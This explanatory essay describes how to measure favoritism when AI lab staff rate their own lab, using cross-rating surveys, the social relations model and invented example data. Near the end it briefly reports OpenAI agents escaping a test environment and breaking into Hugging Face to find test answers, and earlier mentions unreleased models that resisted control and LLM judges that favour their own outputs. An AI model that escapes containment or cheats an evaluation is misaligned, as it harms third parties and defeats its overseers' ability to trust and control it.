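# Measuring in-group favoritism by comparing insiders' and external ratings of AI labs

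## What counts as favoritism when staff rate their own lab

In-group favoritism, the tendency to judge and treat one's own groups better than others, is one of the best-known findings of social psychology. It may affect how staff at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, rate their employers. Employees know the most about how carefully a lab tests its models and how candid it is about accidents, but they also have reasons to think well of it. If they rate their lab as safer or more honest than rivals and outside assessors do, the gap may be due to favoritism, but it may also have reasonable causes.

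When staff rate their own lab, in-group favoritism is best defined narrowly, as rating the lab higher because it is their own, beyond what their evidence supports. An engineer who rates the lab highly because they watched colleagues delay a launch over a failed safety test is not showing favoritism. An engineer who rates it highly because management misled them is not showing favoritism either, though the rating will be wrong. An accurate rating can still be favoritism if the engineer would have given it whatever the evidence was. The definition's weakness is that it ignores how loyalty affects what employees read. If an employee reads only the company's account of an accident out of loyalty, a rating that fits that one-sided account does not count as favoritism.

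No official list of frontier labs exists. *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used the term "AGI labs" mainly for organisations that openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for employees in AI, opened a 2026 survey to staff of those five labs and xAI, but not to staff of the French developer Mistral or the Chinese labs. The choice of labs matters because a lab can look good merely by being compared with worse ones.

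Insiders are the people a lab currently employs, and they do not all see the same things. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). If Marks is right, a lab's average rating of itself depends a good deal on which employees answer. The line between insiders and outsiders is also unclear. Former employees keep their knowledge of the lab and often their shares, and many safety research organisations employ people who used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*).

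Staff might rate a lab's safety practice (what it does to test, secure and monitor its models), its honesty, or whether anyone should trust it with AI far more powerful than today's. Raters can check evidence of a lab's safety practice. To rate whether it can be trusted with far more powerful AI, they have to predict how it would act in a situation nobody has yet seen. They have much less evidence for that, so loyalty presumably affects their ratings more.

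### Minimal groups

Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to find the minimal conditions under which people favor their own group. He and his collaborators planned to start with almost no basis for favoritism and add conditions until discrimination appeared (Otten, 2016, *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*). The participants were boys aged 14 and 15 (*Minimal Group Effect*, a chapter in FORRT's open textbook). In one version, the experimenters sorted them into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Members of a group never met, the groups had no history, and no participant could gain personally from his choices. Each participant then divided rewards between anonymous members of both groups, using tables of permitted splits that set one motive against another. For example, he might have to choose between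 a split that gave his own group 12 points and the other 11, and one that gave his own group 11 and the other 9. The second split gives his group one point less but increases its lead from one point to two.

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, reported two series of such experiments. In the first, participants favored their own group with real rewards and penalties, although only a fairly irrelevant label separated the groups. In the second, maximizing their own group's payout significantly influenced how they divided the money, but maximizing the combined total for both groups did not. The clearest influence was the wish for the largest lead over the other group, even when that meant less money for their own. Otten notes that fairness also strongly influenced the boys' choices.

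Many later experiments reproduced the bias, some with redesigned tables that answered an early complaint about how Tajfel's tables separated the motives. It is less clear what the bias means. Otten reviews several objections, including that participants may expect fellow members to favor them in return, which would make the bias a form of indirect self-interest. Another is that participants pay unrealistic attention to the label because the setting gives them nothing else to consider.

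The experiments establish that membership alone can shift allocations, but they do not settle what happens among well-informed employees. Tajfel's participants had no evidence about either group, so any consistent tilt had to come from membership. Labs do differ, and their staff know a great deal about at least their own. That knowledge might displace favoritism, or it might just give staff better ways to justify it. One experiment in Otten's review suggests that evidence does not always override group membership, though the result may not hold for lab employees because the participants were preschoolers. MacDonald and colleagues assigned the children to a minimal group and showed them one speaker who named familiar objects correctly and another who got them wrong. Children usually trusted the reliable speaker more about new words, but this preference disappeared when the reliable speaker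 came from the other group and the unreliable one from their own.

The number of groups may also matter. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, compared three minimal groups with the usual two and found no significant in-group bias with three. There are more than two frontier labs, so the classic two-group result may overstate how much favoritism to expect from their staff. But lab staff also have much of what Tajfel's design removed, including daily contact with colleagues and money at stake.

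### Some lab must be the best

Staff show favoritism when they rate their own lab higher than their evidence supports. A high rating alone does not show favoritism, because staff at the best lab would be right to rate it highest. Suppose staff at Lab A rate their employer's safety practice 8 out of 10 and staff at Lab B rate theirs 6. If the evidence each group has supports an 8 for Lab A and a 4 for Lab B, only Lab B's staff have inflated their rating, even though it is the lower of the two.

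The same problem arises when individuals rate themselves. Heine and Renshaw observe in *Interjudge Agreement, Self-Enhancement, and Liking* that some people really are better than average, so a flattering self-rating shows bias only when compared with a benchmark. They recruited 108 members of close-knit student groups in Japan and the United States, who rated themselves and their groupmates on 30 traits. Each person's benchmark was the average of their groupmates' ratings of them. Among the Americans, 62% saw themselves more positively than their groupmates did, while 84% of the Japanese saw themselves less positively. Anyone who assumes that every group inflates its own score may therefore correct for a bias that isn't there. But these groupmates knew each other fairly well. Rival labs and outside assessors mostly see a lab from the outside, so a gap between their ratings and the staff's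 has more possible causes.

### Five explanations of a gap

Suppose a sound benchmark exists and the staff of Lab A rate their employer above it. Favoritism is one explanation. For example, an engineer at Lab A might read two incident reports with nearly the same facts and see her own lab's report as a sign of candor but Lab B's as a sign of carelessness. She would reverse these judgments if the lab names were switched.

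Inside knowledge is another explanation, since staff may have seen good work that outsiders have not, but it can also lower a rating. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. An assessor who sees only released models lacks this information. Staff who know something alarming may therefore be favoring their lab even when their ratings match those of outsiders.

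Self-selection can create a gap between insiders' and external ratings even if employment changes nobody's mind, because people who already think well of a lab are more likely to join it and stay. Olson writes that Anthropic's leaders broke away from OpenAI out of concern for safety. People who share their view of the two companies have an obvious reason to apply to Anthropic and not OpenAI. The gap also widens when critics leave. Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." His departure presumably raised the average opinion of Anthropic among its staff a little. Nolan reports Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff work on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Even if he is right about his former colleagues, their belief could come from loyalty, knowledge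 or self-selection.

Raters may also mean different things by "safe". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Mistral, whose models are open-weight (customers can download and adapt them), objected that the approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. In a statement in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral presented independent scrutiny of open models as a check on a handful of companies that decide in private what is safe. Mistral has an interest in that view, but an employee who sincerely holds it could rate Mistral well above the Index without disputing any of its facts.

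The last explanation, strategic answering, concerns what respondents report rather than what they believe. Someone who expects the results to reach the press may give the answer that suits the employer. Employees can have a lot of money at stake. According to Cameron, Anthropic employees' options and other equity were worth over $270 billion at the closing price on the day the company listed its shares in November 2026. Fear can also lead employees to answer this way. OpenAI drew criticism in May 2024 for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy it has since removed, as The Information notes.

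It is unclear how often such motives change an answer. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the marketing agency Movchan, which found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. This is weak evidence about staff ratings, because the respondents may not have worked at frontier labs and keeping quiet in a meeting differs from giving a false answer on an anonymous form. Some lab staff do speak up. More than 1,300 employees across frontier labs signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and two current Anthropic employees publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. A financial interest also does not make a favorable opinion insincere. Olson quotes the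 investor Gavin Baker, who called Anthropic's chief executive surely sincere in proposing regulation that would also be good for his business.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, and the size of a gap does not show how much each contributes. Telling them apart requires further tests, such as following people who change employers.

### Raising one's own group, lowering others

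Staff who rate their lab above its rivals may be overrating their own lab or underrating the others. Psychologists long treated these as parts of the same bias. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that they are separable and that the first explains much of what researchers had called bias. She and Donald Campbell had studied how 30 ethnic groups in East Africa saw one another. Almost all the groups rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as trustworthiness and honesty, which are close to the qualities at issue with AI labs. Yet how highly a group regarded itself had essentially no correlation with how much social distance it kept from outsiders.

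Laboratory experiments mostly support this. Tajfel's first series included penalties, but according to Otten, later research found that the minimal-group bias largely disappears when participants hand out punishments or negative traits instead of good things. In *The contributions of positive outgroup and negative ingroup evaluation to implicit bias*, Calanchini, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) likewise summarize the evidence as showing more love of "us" than hatred of "them". Definitions of prejudice tend to miss this. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) reviewed scholarly definitions and found that they fit the dictionary's, which ties prejudice to hostility. An AI lab's staff could overrate their employer without any hostility towards competitors.

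AI labs may be a harder case than most because they seem to meet both conditions under which, according to Brewer, attachment to one's own group can turn into hostility: a belief in its moral superiority and a sense that another group threatens it. Labs compete directly, and Marks listed fear of "less responsible" competitors among the reasons companies keep building. Experiments with real groups, including German political parties, found more hostility where moral beliefs divided people, but such groups also have a history of conflict. To remove that history, Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, sorted strangers into artificial groups, some supposedly defined by moral outlook. Participants then divided money among several pools. Two pools paid their own group equally well, but one also took money from the other group, so choosing it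 harmed the other group with no extra benefit to their own. Across three preregistered experiments, the morality-based groups showed some extra favoritism towards their own members but no extra hostility. Shared moral conviction therefore does not seem to be enough to make people harm their rivals, but the experiments did not test it in combination with a commercial race.

People do not always favor their own group. Calanchini and colleagues studied members of lower-status groups who preferred the higher-status group, and found that the preference came more from warmth towards the other group than from dislike of their own. The groups differed by race, age and sexual orientation, and the preference appears mainly on indirect measures such as reaction times. When asked directly, members of such groups generally favor their own. Even so, staff of a lab with a poor reputation for safety might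 sincerely rate a rival above it.

Testing whether staff overrate their own lab or underrate the others requires a cross-rating survey, in which staff of several labs each rate all the labs, including their own, on the same questions. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no published survey of this kind among frontier-lab staff, though they did not cover informal polls on workplace apps such as Blind. The closest surveys were designed for other purposes. GovAI asked experts what labs should do, not how well each lab does it. AIWI asks lab staff what stops them from raising concerns, lets them withhold their employer's name, and promises not to compare or rank companies. That promise gives staff less reason to slant their answers to help or hurt an employer, but it also rules out the comparison that a study of favoritism needs.

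## Having staff of every lab rate every lab

A cross-rating survey produces a grid of ratings. Each row holds the ratings one lab's staff gave, and each column holds the ratings one lab received. A lab's row and column cross at the rating its staff gave their own employer. An analyst looking for favoritism could compare that rating with the ones the same staff gave rival labs, or with the ones rival labs' staff gave that lab. Either comparison can mislead, even if everyone answers honestly. Psychologists studying how people rate themselves and one another worked out why.

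### Two measures of self-flattery

Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) traced a long dispute about self-flattery to two definitions that researchers had not distinguished. In the first, which goes back to Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison, people flatter themselves if they see themselves more positively than they see others. In the second, which goes back to Gordon Allport's idea of self-insight, they do so if they see themselves more positively than others see them.

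The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. Kwan, Diaz and colleagues (2011), in *Self as the Target and the Perceiver*, imagine four friends who audition for a singing group. One of them, Avani, tells the others that she sang badly but they sang much worse. The judges then give her 10 out of 10. By the first definition she flatters herself, because she places herself above her friends, but by the second she is too modest, because the judges thought better of her than she did. The first definition doesn't account for Avani being the best singer, and the second doesn't account for her being harsh about everybody.

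This confusion affected research findings. People who flatter themselves by the first definition had seemed better adjusted psychologically, but *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* (Kwan, John and colleagues, 2008) found that the link disappeared after controlling for how well other people regarded the person. Being well liked apparently accounted for part of what had looked like a benefit of self-flattery.

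### The social relations model

Kwan and her co-authors used the social relations model to separate these influences. Kenny (2021) says he and Larry La Voie developed the model in the late 1970s. It splits one person's rating of another into three parts. The perceiver effect is how the rater tends to see people in general, the target effect is how people in general see the person rated, and the relationship effect is what is specific to this rater's view of this person. If Alan thinks Debby is very intelligent, he may think most people are, most people may think she is, or he may see something in her that others do not.

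A single rating cannot show which part is responsible for it. Each rater has to judge several targets, and each target needs several raters, so most studies have every member of a group rate every other member, a design known as a round robin. The raters and targets need not be individual people. Back and Kenny list applications to dogs, mice and countries in *The Social Relations Model*, and Boldry and Kashy used the model to study how groups of cadets saw one another.

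Raters differ too much in generosity to ignore. In typical ratings of personality traits, Back and Kenny attribute about 20% of the variation to the raters' general tendencies and only 15% to what raters agree on about the targets. Another 20% comes from particular relationships between raters and targets, and 45% from error. Those figures describe individuals, and averaging over many employees of a lab would cancel much of the error and many personal quirks, but not any strictness or generosity that colleagues share.

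The original model leaves out self-ratings. The 2004 paper added them by treating a self-rating as the case where the rater and the target are the same person. A self-rating can then be high for three reasons: the person rates everybody generously, other people also think well of the person, or the person has an inflated view of themselves. Only the last is self-flattery, so the analyst estimates the first two from people's ratings of others, uses them to predict the self-rating, and treats the remainder as self-flattery.

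### The model applied to four invented labs

In a cross-rating survey of AI labs, a lab's staff take the place of the individual rater and the lab takes the place of the self. The model becomes:

rating = overall mean + rater leniency + agreed score + own-lab effect

The own-lab effect appears only where staff rate their own employer. The overall mean is the average of all ratings staff give to labs other than their own. Leniency and the agreed score are differences from that mean, so a strict group of raters has negative leniency. Agreed scores quoted from here on have the mean added back, because they are easier to read on the survey's scale.

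All numbers for Labs A to D are invented, including the following ratings of safety practice on a scale from 0 to 10. Bold marks the ratings that staff give their own lab.

| Raters (invented data) | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's staff | **7.5** | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Lab B's staff | 7 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Lab C's staff | 7.5 | 6.5 | **6** | 3.5 |
| Lab D's staff | 7 | 6 | 5 | **5** |

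The two simple comparisons and the model give these results:

| Lab (invented data) | Own rating minus ratings given to rivals | Own rating minus ratings received from rivals | Own-lab effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

By the first comparison, Lab A's staff favor their employer most and Lab D's staff are modest. The second comparison completely reverses this order. In the model, Lab D's staff have the largest own-lab effect, Labs A and B tie for second, and Lab C has the smallest.

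The orders differ because each simple comparison adds something to the own-lab effect. In this example the labs' agreed scores are 7 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D. The first comparison adds a lab's lead over its rivals in agreed score. Lab A's score of 7 is 2.33 above its rivals' average of 4.67, and adding the own-lab effect of 1.0 gives 3.33. Lab D's score is 3 points below its rivals' average, so adding its own-lab effect of 2.0 gives −1.0. Its staff look humble because they rate their lab below A and B and level with C, but everyone else rates it far below all three.

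The second comparison adds the difference between the staff's leniency and that of the other raters to the own-lab effect. Lab A's staff are the strictest, with a leniency of −0.5, while the other three groups average 0.17. This difference of −0.67 makes their own-lab effect of 1.0 look like 0.33. Lab C's staff are the most generous, at 0.5, so their gap is more than twice their own-lab effect.

Researchers who use language models to grade the output of language models have met the same problem. A model may score its own answers highly because it favors them or because they are good. To separate these explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a model gives its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' real quality. This accounts for quality, but a model that grades everything generously would still seem to favor itself. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou,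 Fogliato and colleagues (2025) therefore accounted for leniency too. They had nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer 596 prompts and grade one another's answers, while three trained human annotators scored each answer independently. After adjusting for the human scores and each model's general leniency, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and the small model Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

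Raters can also agree on a score that is wrong. Rival labs' staff may all rely on the same press coverage, in which case their agreement reflects a lab's reputation more than its practice. Similarly, *Judging the Judges* (2018) cites research showing that figure skating judges overrate skaters with good reputations. If Lab D has quietly improved and only its staff know, their knowledge will show up in the model as part of the own-lab effect.

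### Working out one lab's effect by hand

Nobody needs special software to calculate an own-lab effect. For Lab A, the calculation starts with how far A's staff rate their own lab above its rivals, which is 7.5 minus the average of 5.5, 4.5 and 2.5, or 3.33. Part of that contrast is deserved, since everyone thinks Lab A is good. To find out how much, the analyst computes the same contrast for the other labs' staff and leaves out the rating each group gave its own employer:

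- Lab B's staff rate A at 7 and the other two rivals, C and D, at 5 and 3. The contrast is 7 − 4 = 3.
- Lab C's staff rate A at 7.5 and B and D at 6.5 and 3.5. The contrast is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5.
- Lab D's staff rate A at 7 and B and C at 6 and 5. The contrast is 7 − 5.5 = 1.5.

These three contrasts average 2.33, and 3.33 − 2.33 leaves an own-lab effect of 1.0.

Leniency cancels out because each contrast subtracts ratings by the same people. If Lab C's staff added a point to every rating, their contrast would still be 2.5. Lab A's real lead cancels out because both numbers in the final subtraction include it. The three contrasts differ only because each group compares Lab A with a different pair of rivals. The pairs cover each rival equally often, so the average of the contrasts matches the comparison Lab A's own staff make. When every lab counts equally and no ratings are missing, this calculation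 gives the same answer as fitting the model by least squares, even if the ratings don't fit the model perfectly.

Standard software can mislead analysts who don't read its definitions. *TripleR*, by Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle, describes a free package for analyzing round robins that can calculate an index of self-enhancement based on the 2004 paper. The package's manual page, *Triple R*, defines the index as the self-rating minus the perceiver effect, the target effect and the average of all self-ratings. Because of that last subtraction, the index always averages zero across the group, so it shows who flatters themselves more than the others do but not whether people flatter themselves on average. For the invented labs it would be about −0.1 for A and B, −0.6 for C and 0.9 for D, as though three of the four groups of staff were too modest. If the staff of every lab overrated their employer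 by two points, the index would be zero for all of them. An analyst who wants the own-lab effect has to subtract the average rating given to rivals instead of the average self-rating.

### Why the survey needs at least three labs

A survey of Labs A and B alone would yield four ratings. A's staff give 7.5 to their own lab and 5.5 to B, and B's staff give 7 to both. Without a further assumption, the analyst could not use these four ratings to work out all five unknowns: the overall mean, the difference in leniency between the two groups, the difference between the labs' agreed scores, and an own-lab effect for each lab.

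The four ratings determine the sum of the two own-lab effects, but not the size of each. The sum is 2 points, which is the total of the ratings staff give their own labs minus the total they give the rival lab. If Lab A deserves a score one point higher than Lab B, each group of staff overrates its employer by 1. If the labs are equally good, A's staff overrate their lab by 2 and B's staff by 0. If A deserves a two-point lead, A's staff overrate their lab by 0 and B's staff by 2. Surveying more employees would measure the four ratings more precisely, but it would not show which of these cases is true.

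The staff of a third lab can settle it, because they rate both A and B and work for neither. Three labs yield nine ratings, from which the analyst must estimate eight numbers, which leaves one piece of information to check whether the model fits. A's rating of B, B's rating of C and C's rating of A should add up to the same total as the three ratings in the opposite direction. In the invented data both totals are 18. If they differed by more than chance allows, the analyst would know that some lab's staff rated a rival unusually high or low, but not which staff or which rival. Three labs are the minimum, but four or more are much better, because four leave five pieces of information for such checks. The number of employees to survey at each lab depends on how much colleagues disagree.

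### When raters use the scale differently

The model allows some raters to be stricter than others, but it assumes that all of them spread their ratings equally widely. Staff who use more of the scale than other raters will seem to overrate their own lab if it is good and underrate it if it is bad. Suppose Lab A's staff feel no loyalty but stretch every lab's distance from 5 by half, turning the agreed scores of 7, 6, 5 and 3 into 8, 6.5, 5 and 2. The hand calculation would then give Lab A an own-lab effect of 1.17. If Lab D's staff did the same, they would seem to underrate their own lab by 1.5.

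Spiliopoulou and colleagues dealt with this by estimating, for each model, how strongly its grades rise with the human scores. A lab survey could do the same for each lab's staff, but with four labs, each group rates only three rivals, which is very little data for estimating how widely the group spreads its ratings. Having everyone also rate some other organizations, both good and bad, would help.

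Favoritism can also be hard to detect when most scores are near the top of the scale. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the models' average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, where 1 is the maximum, so favoritism had little room to raise them. If employees give every well-known lab a 9 or 10, the own-lab effect may be small only because they could not rate their own lab any higher.

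Asking staff to rank the labs would remove differences in leniency, since everyone has the same places to assign. The 2008 studies found that rankings made the comparison with others' views equivalent to the full model, but also that rankings have limitations as a measure of self-enhancement. Turning the invented ratings into ranks shows one limitation. Lab A's staff put their lab first, and so does everyone else, so their own-lab effect of 1.0 disappears. Lab B's staff tie their lab with A for first place, and Lab D's staff tie theirs with C for third, each half a place higher than other raters put it. Labs B and D therefore look equally biased, although D's own-lab effect is twice as large. Raters also can't move one lab up a ranking without moving another down.

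### Boosting one's own lab or marking down its rivals

Lab A's staff could have produced their own-lab effect of 1.0 in two ways. They may be somewhat strict raters, with a leniency of −0.5, who add a point for their own employer. Or they may be somewhat generous raters, with a leniency of 0.5, who apply their usual leniency to their own employer and take a point off each rival. Both accounts predict the same four ratings. The model's estimates match the first account because its leniency term is based only on the ratings that staff give to competitors.

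A reference target, an organization outside the competition that everyone rates, can help distinguish a boost for one's own lab from strictness towards rivals. Suppose the survey adds a drug manufacturer, and the staff of Labs B, C and D rate its safety practice 6, 6.5 and 6. These invented ratings match how leniently they rated AI labs. If A's staff give the manufacturer 5.5, they are as strict with it as with their rivals, so the extra point is a boost for their own lab. If they give it 6.5, they are generous raters who are strict with competitors.

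Using the drug manufacturer as the only reference target can show that Lab A's staff mark down rivals more than other labs' staff do, but it can't reveal a bias that all four groups share. If each group takes a point off every competitor, every lab looks one point worse relative to the manufacturer when its rivals rate it. To detect this shared bias, the survey also needs raters who work for none of the labs and who rate both the labs and the manufacturer.

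The reference target has to suit the questions. Staff can judge how carefully a drug manufacturer tests its products before release or how openly it reports accidents, but a question about securing model weights would make no sense. No lab's staff should have a special reason to like or dislike the target, which rules out major investors, suppliers and customers of one of the labs. Using several reference targets is also safer. If A's staff distrust the drug industry, using a drug manufacturer as the only target would make them look stricter than they are.

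Gymnastics judging is a natural example of this design, because judges mark their compatriots, their compatriots' closest competitors and many gymnasts who are neither. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, used marks from 21 competitions to estimate bias in favor of compatriots separately from bias against their closest competitors. They measured the quality of a performance by the panel's median mark, because a few biased judges hardly move a median, and adjusted for how strict each judge generally was. Of the 46,748 marks in men's artistic gymnastics, 909 went to compatriots and 3,006 to gymnasts ranked immediately ahead of or behind a compatriot.

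These judges overrated their compatriots by about half of a typical judging error, and by about two thirds for the best compatriots in finals. But they did not mark down their compatriots' direct competitors in any of the five disciplines. This fits the evidence from psychology that people are more willing to favor their own side than to harm the other. However, *Judging the Judges* cites a study of the sport at the 1984 Olympics in which judges both favored compatriots and marked down their competitors. Judges also work under detailed rules and in front of officials, and Heiniger and Mercier note that a mark far from the panel's attracts suspicion immediately. Employees who fill in an anonymous survey don't have these reasons to hold back.

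### Feuds and alliances

The model treats the staff of other labs as neutral judges. If two labs are feuding, they are not. Suppose that staff of Labs A and B come to dislike each other's employer, and each group takes 1.5 points off its rating of the other. A's staff now give B 4 instead of 5.5, and B's staff give A 5.5 instead of 7. No one has changed their opinion of their own lab, but every own-lab effect changes:

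| Lab (invented data) | No feud | Feud between A and B | Feud, with agreed scores from unaffiliated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The feud doubles the estimated own-lab effects for the two labs involved. It lowers their agreed scores, so their staff's unchanged ratings of their own labs look more inflated. It also makes both groups look like stricter raters, which lowers the ratings the model predicts they would give their own labs. The model underestimates the effects for the other two labs, and Lab C's staff now appear to have no bias.

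Feuds of this kind are plausible, because dislike tends to be mutual. Schönbrodt and colleagues report that when one person particularly likes another, the feeling is usually returned, with correlations from 0.26 among recent acquaintances to 0.61 among people who have known each other a long time. Back and Kenny add that judgments of traits show little or no such reciprocity. If the same holds for organizations, a feud would distort answers about particular safety practices less than answers about which labs the respondent trusts. However, this evidence comes from individuals who know each other, and staff of competing labs may have stronger grounds for a shared grudge.

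Unaffiliated raters are the best protection. They might be academics, auditors or government evaluators who know the labs' work but have never been employed by one. Suppose a panel of them gives the four labs 7, 6, 5 and 3, and the analyst uses these as the agreed scores. The errors for Labs C and D then disappear, as the last column of the table shows. The errors for A and B shrink only by half, because A's staff really do rate one competitor very harshly, which still makes them look like strict raters. Reference targets would remove the remaining errors, since A's staff would rate those targets at their usual level. However, unaffiliated raters know less about what happens inside a lab and may depend more on its reputation.

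The analyst should also repeat the calculation, leaving out a different group of raters each time. In the example with the feud and no unaffiliated raters, Lab A's own-lab effect is 2.0 with all raters included. It falls to 1.6 without Lab B's staff but rises to 2.2 without the staff of C or D. This pattern points to B's staff as the source of the distortion. Without the feud, all of these calculations would give 1.0. In a real survey the results would also vary a little by chance, so only a large shift would be meaningful.

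In the invented example, deleting the ratings that the two feuding labs gave each other would restore all four own-lab effects exactly. But harsh ratings are not always unfair, and an analyst who deletes them after seeing the results can produce almost any conclusion. If two labs have a known dispute, such as a lawsuit, the analyst can announce before the survey that they will report the results both with and without those ratings.

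Alliances cause the opposite error. If staff of two labs rate each other's employer especially highly, their own-lab effects look smaller and those of the other labs look larger. Heiniger and Mercier cite evidence of vote trading in figure skating, where judges reinforced one another's national bias. Alliances can also exist without any agreement. The language models that favored their own answers also gave higher scores to answers from other models by the same developer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues handled this by adding a separate term for related pairs to their statistical model. A survey of labs could include a similar term for pairs of labs linked by investment or a common founder, if there are enough other pairs to estimate how competitors ordinarily rate each other.

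## What the outside safety ratings measure

Analysts who want unaffiliated raters may not need to recruit a panel, because several organizations already publish assessments of AI labs. Some grade companies, some score companies' published policies, and some test models. If an analyst compares staff members' answers about how carefully their lab works with a rating of its published policies, a gap is weak evidence of favoritism, because the two measure different things.

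### How experts grade labs for the AI Safety Index

The broadest external rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute chose nine companies, mainly by how highly their models ranked on the public leaderboard Arena, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators. An indicator is a specific practice or result, such as paying outsiders to find flaws in a model. The indicators belong to six domains:

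- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how thoroughly a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check those tests.
- Current harms (9) covers how its models perform on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, military use and its response to serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers its published policy for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers its plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
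- Governance and accountability (4) covers its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers its openness about models, risks and incidents, and its stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence comes from public sources, including research papers, company policies, news reports and the technical documents that accompany new models. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters companies seldom disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

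Seven experts graded this evidence, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave every company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

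| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
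| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

A company's grades can vary widely between domains. Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing, where it was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how its models should behave. It earned a D+ for existential safety, where the reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". An Anthropic employee who takes "safety" to mean openness would therefore expect a much higher grade than a colleague who takes it to mean a plan for controlling superhuman AI.

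The numerical scores are more useful for comparisons than the letters. The scorecard gives each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A C+ requires at least 2.3, so OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C when its score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28. Axios also reported a C, but the institute's own text calls 2.28 a C+.

### The Index as a benchmark for staff ratings

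The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim. It often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely discloses little. For example, the Index does not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, because companies rarely publish this. The institute also concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. One indicator comes close to measuring culture by assessing whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, based on evidence that includes leaders' behavior and past incidents. Staff experience the culture every day, so they could reasonably rate their lab above or below its grade in the Index.

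The evidence behind the outside ratings can also be out of date by the time insiders are surveyed. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI employees who answered a survey in December would presumably know about this, but the Index's reviewers graded the company before it happened.

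The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's grade. For example, a company without a public whistleblower policy can describe its protections in the survey, and the reviewers can then give it credit for them.

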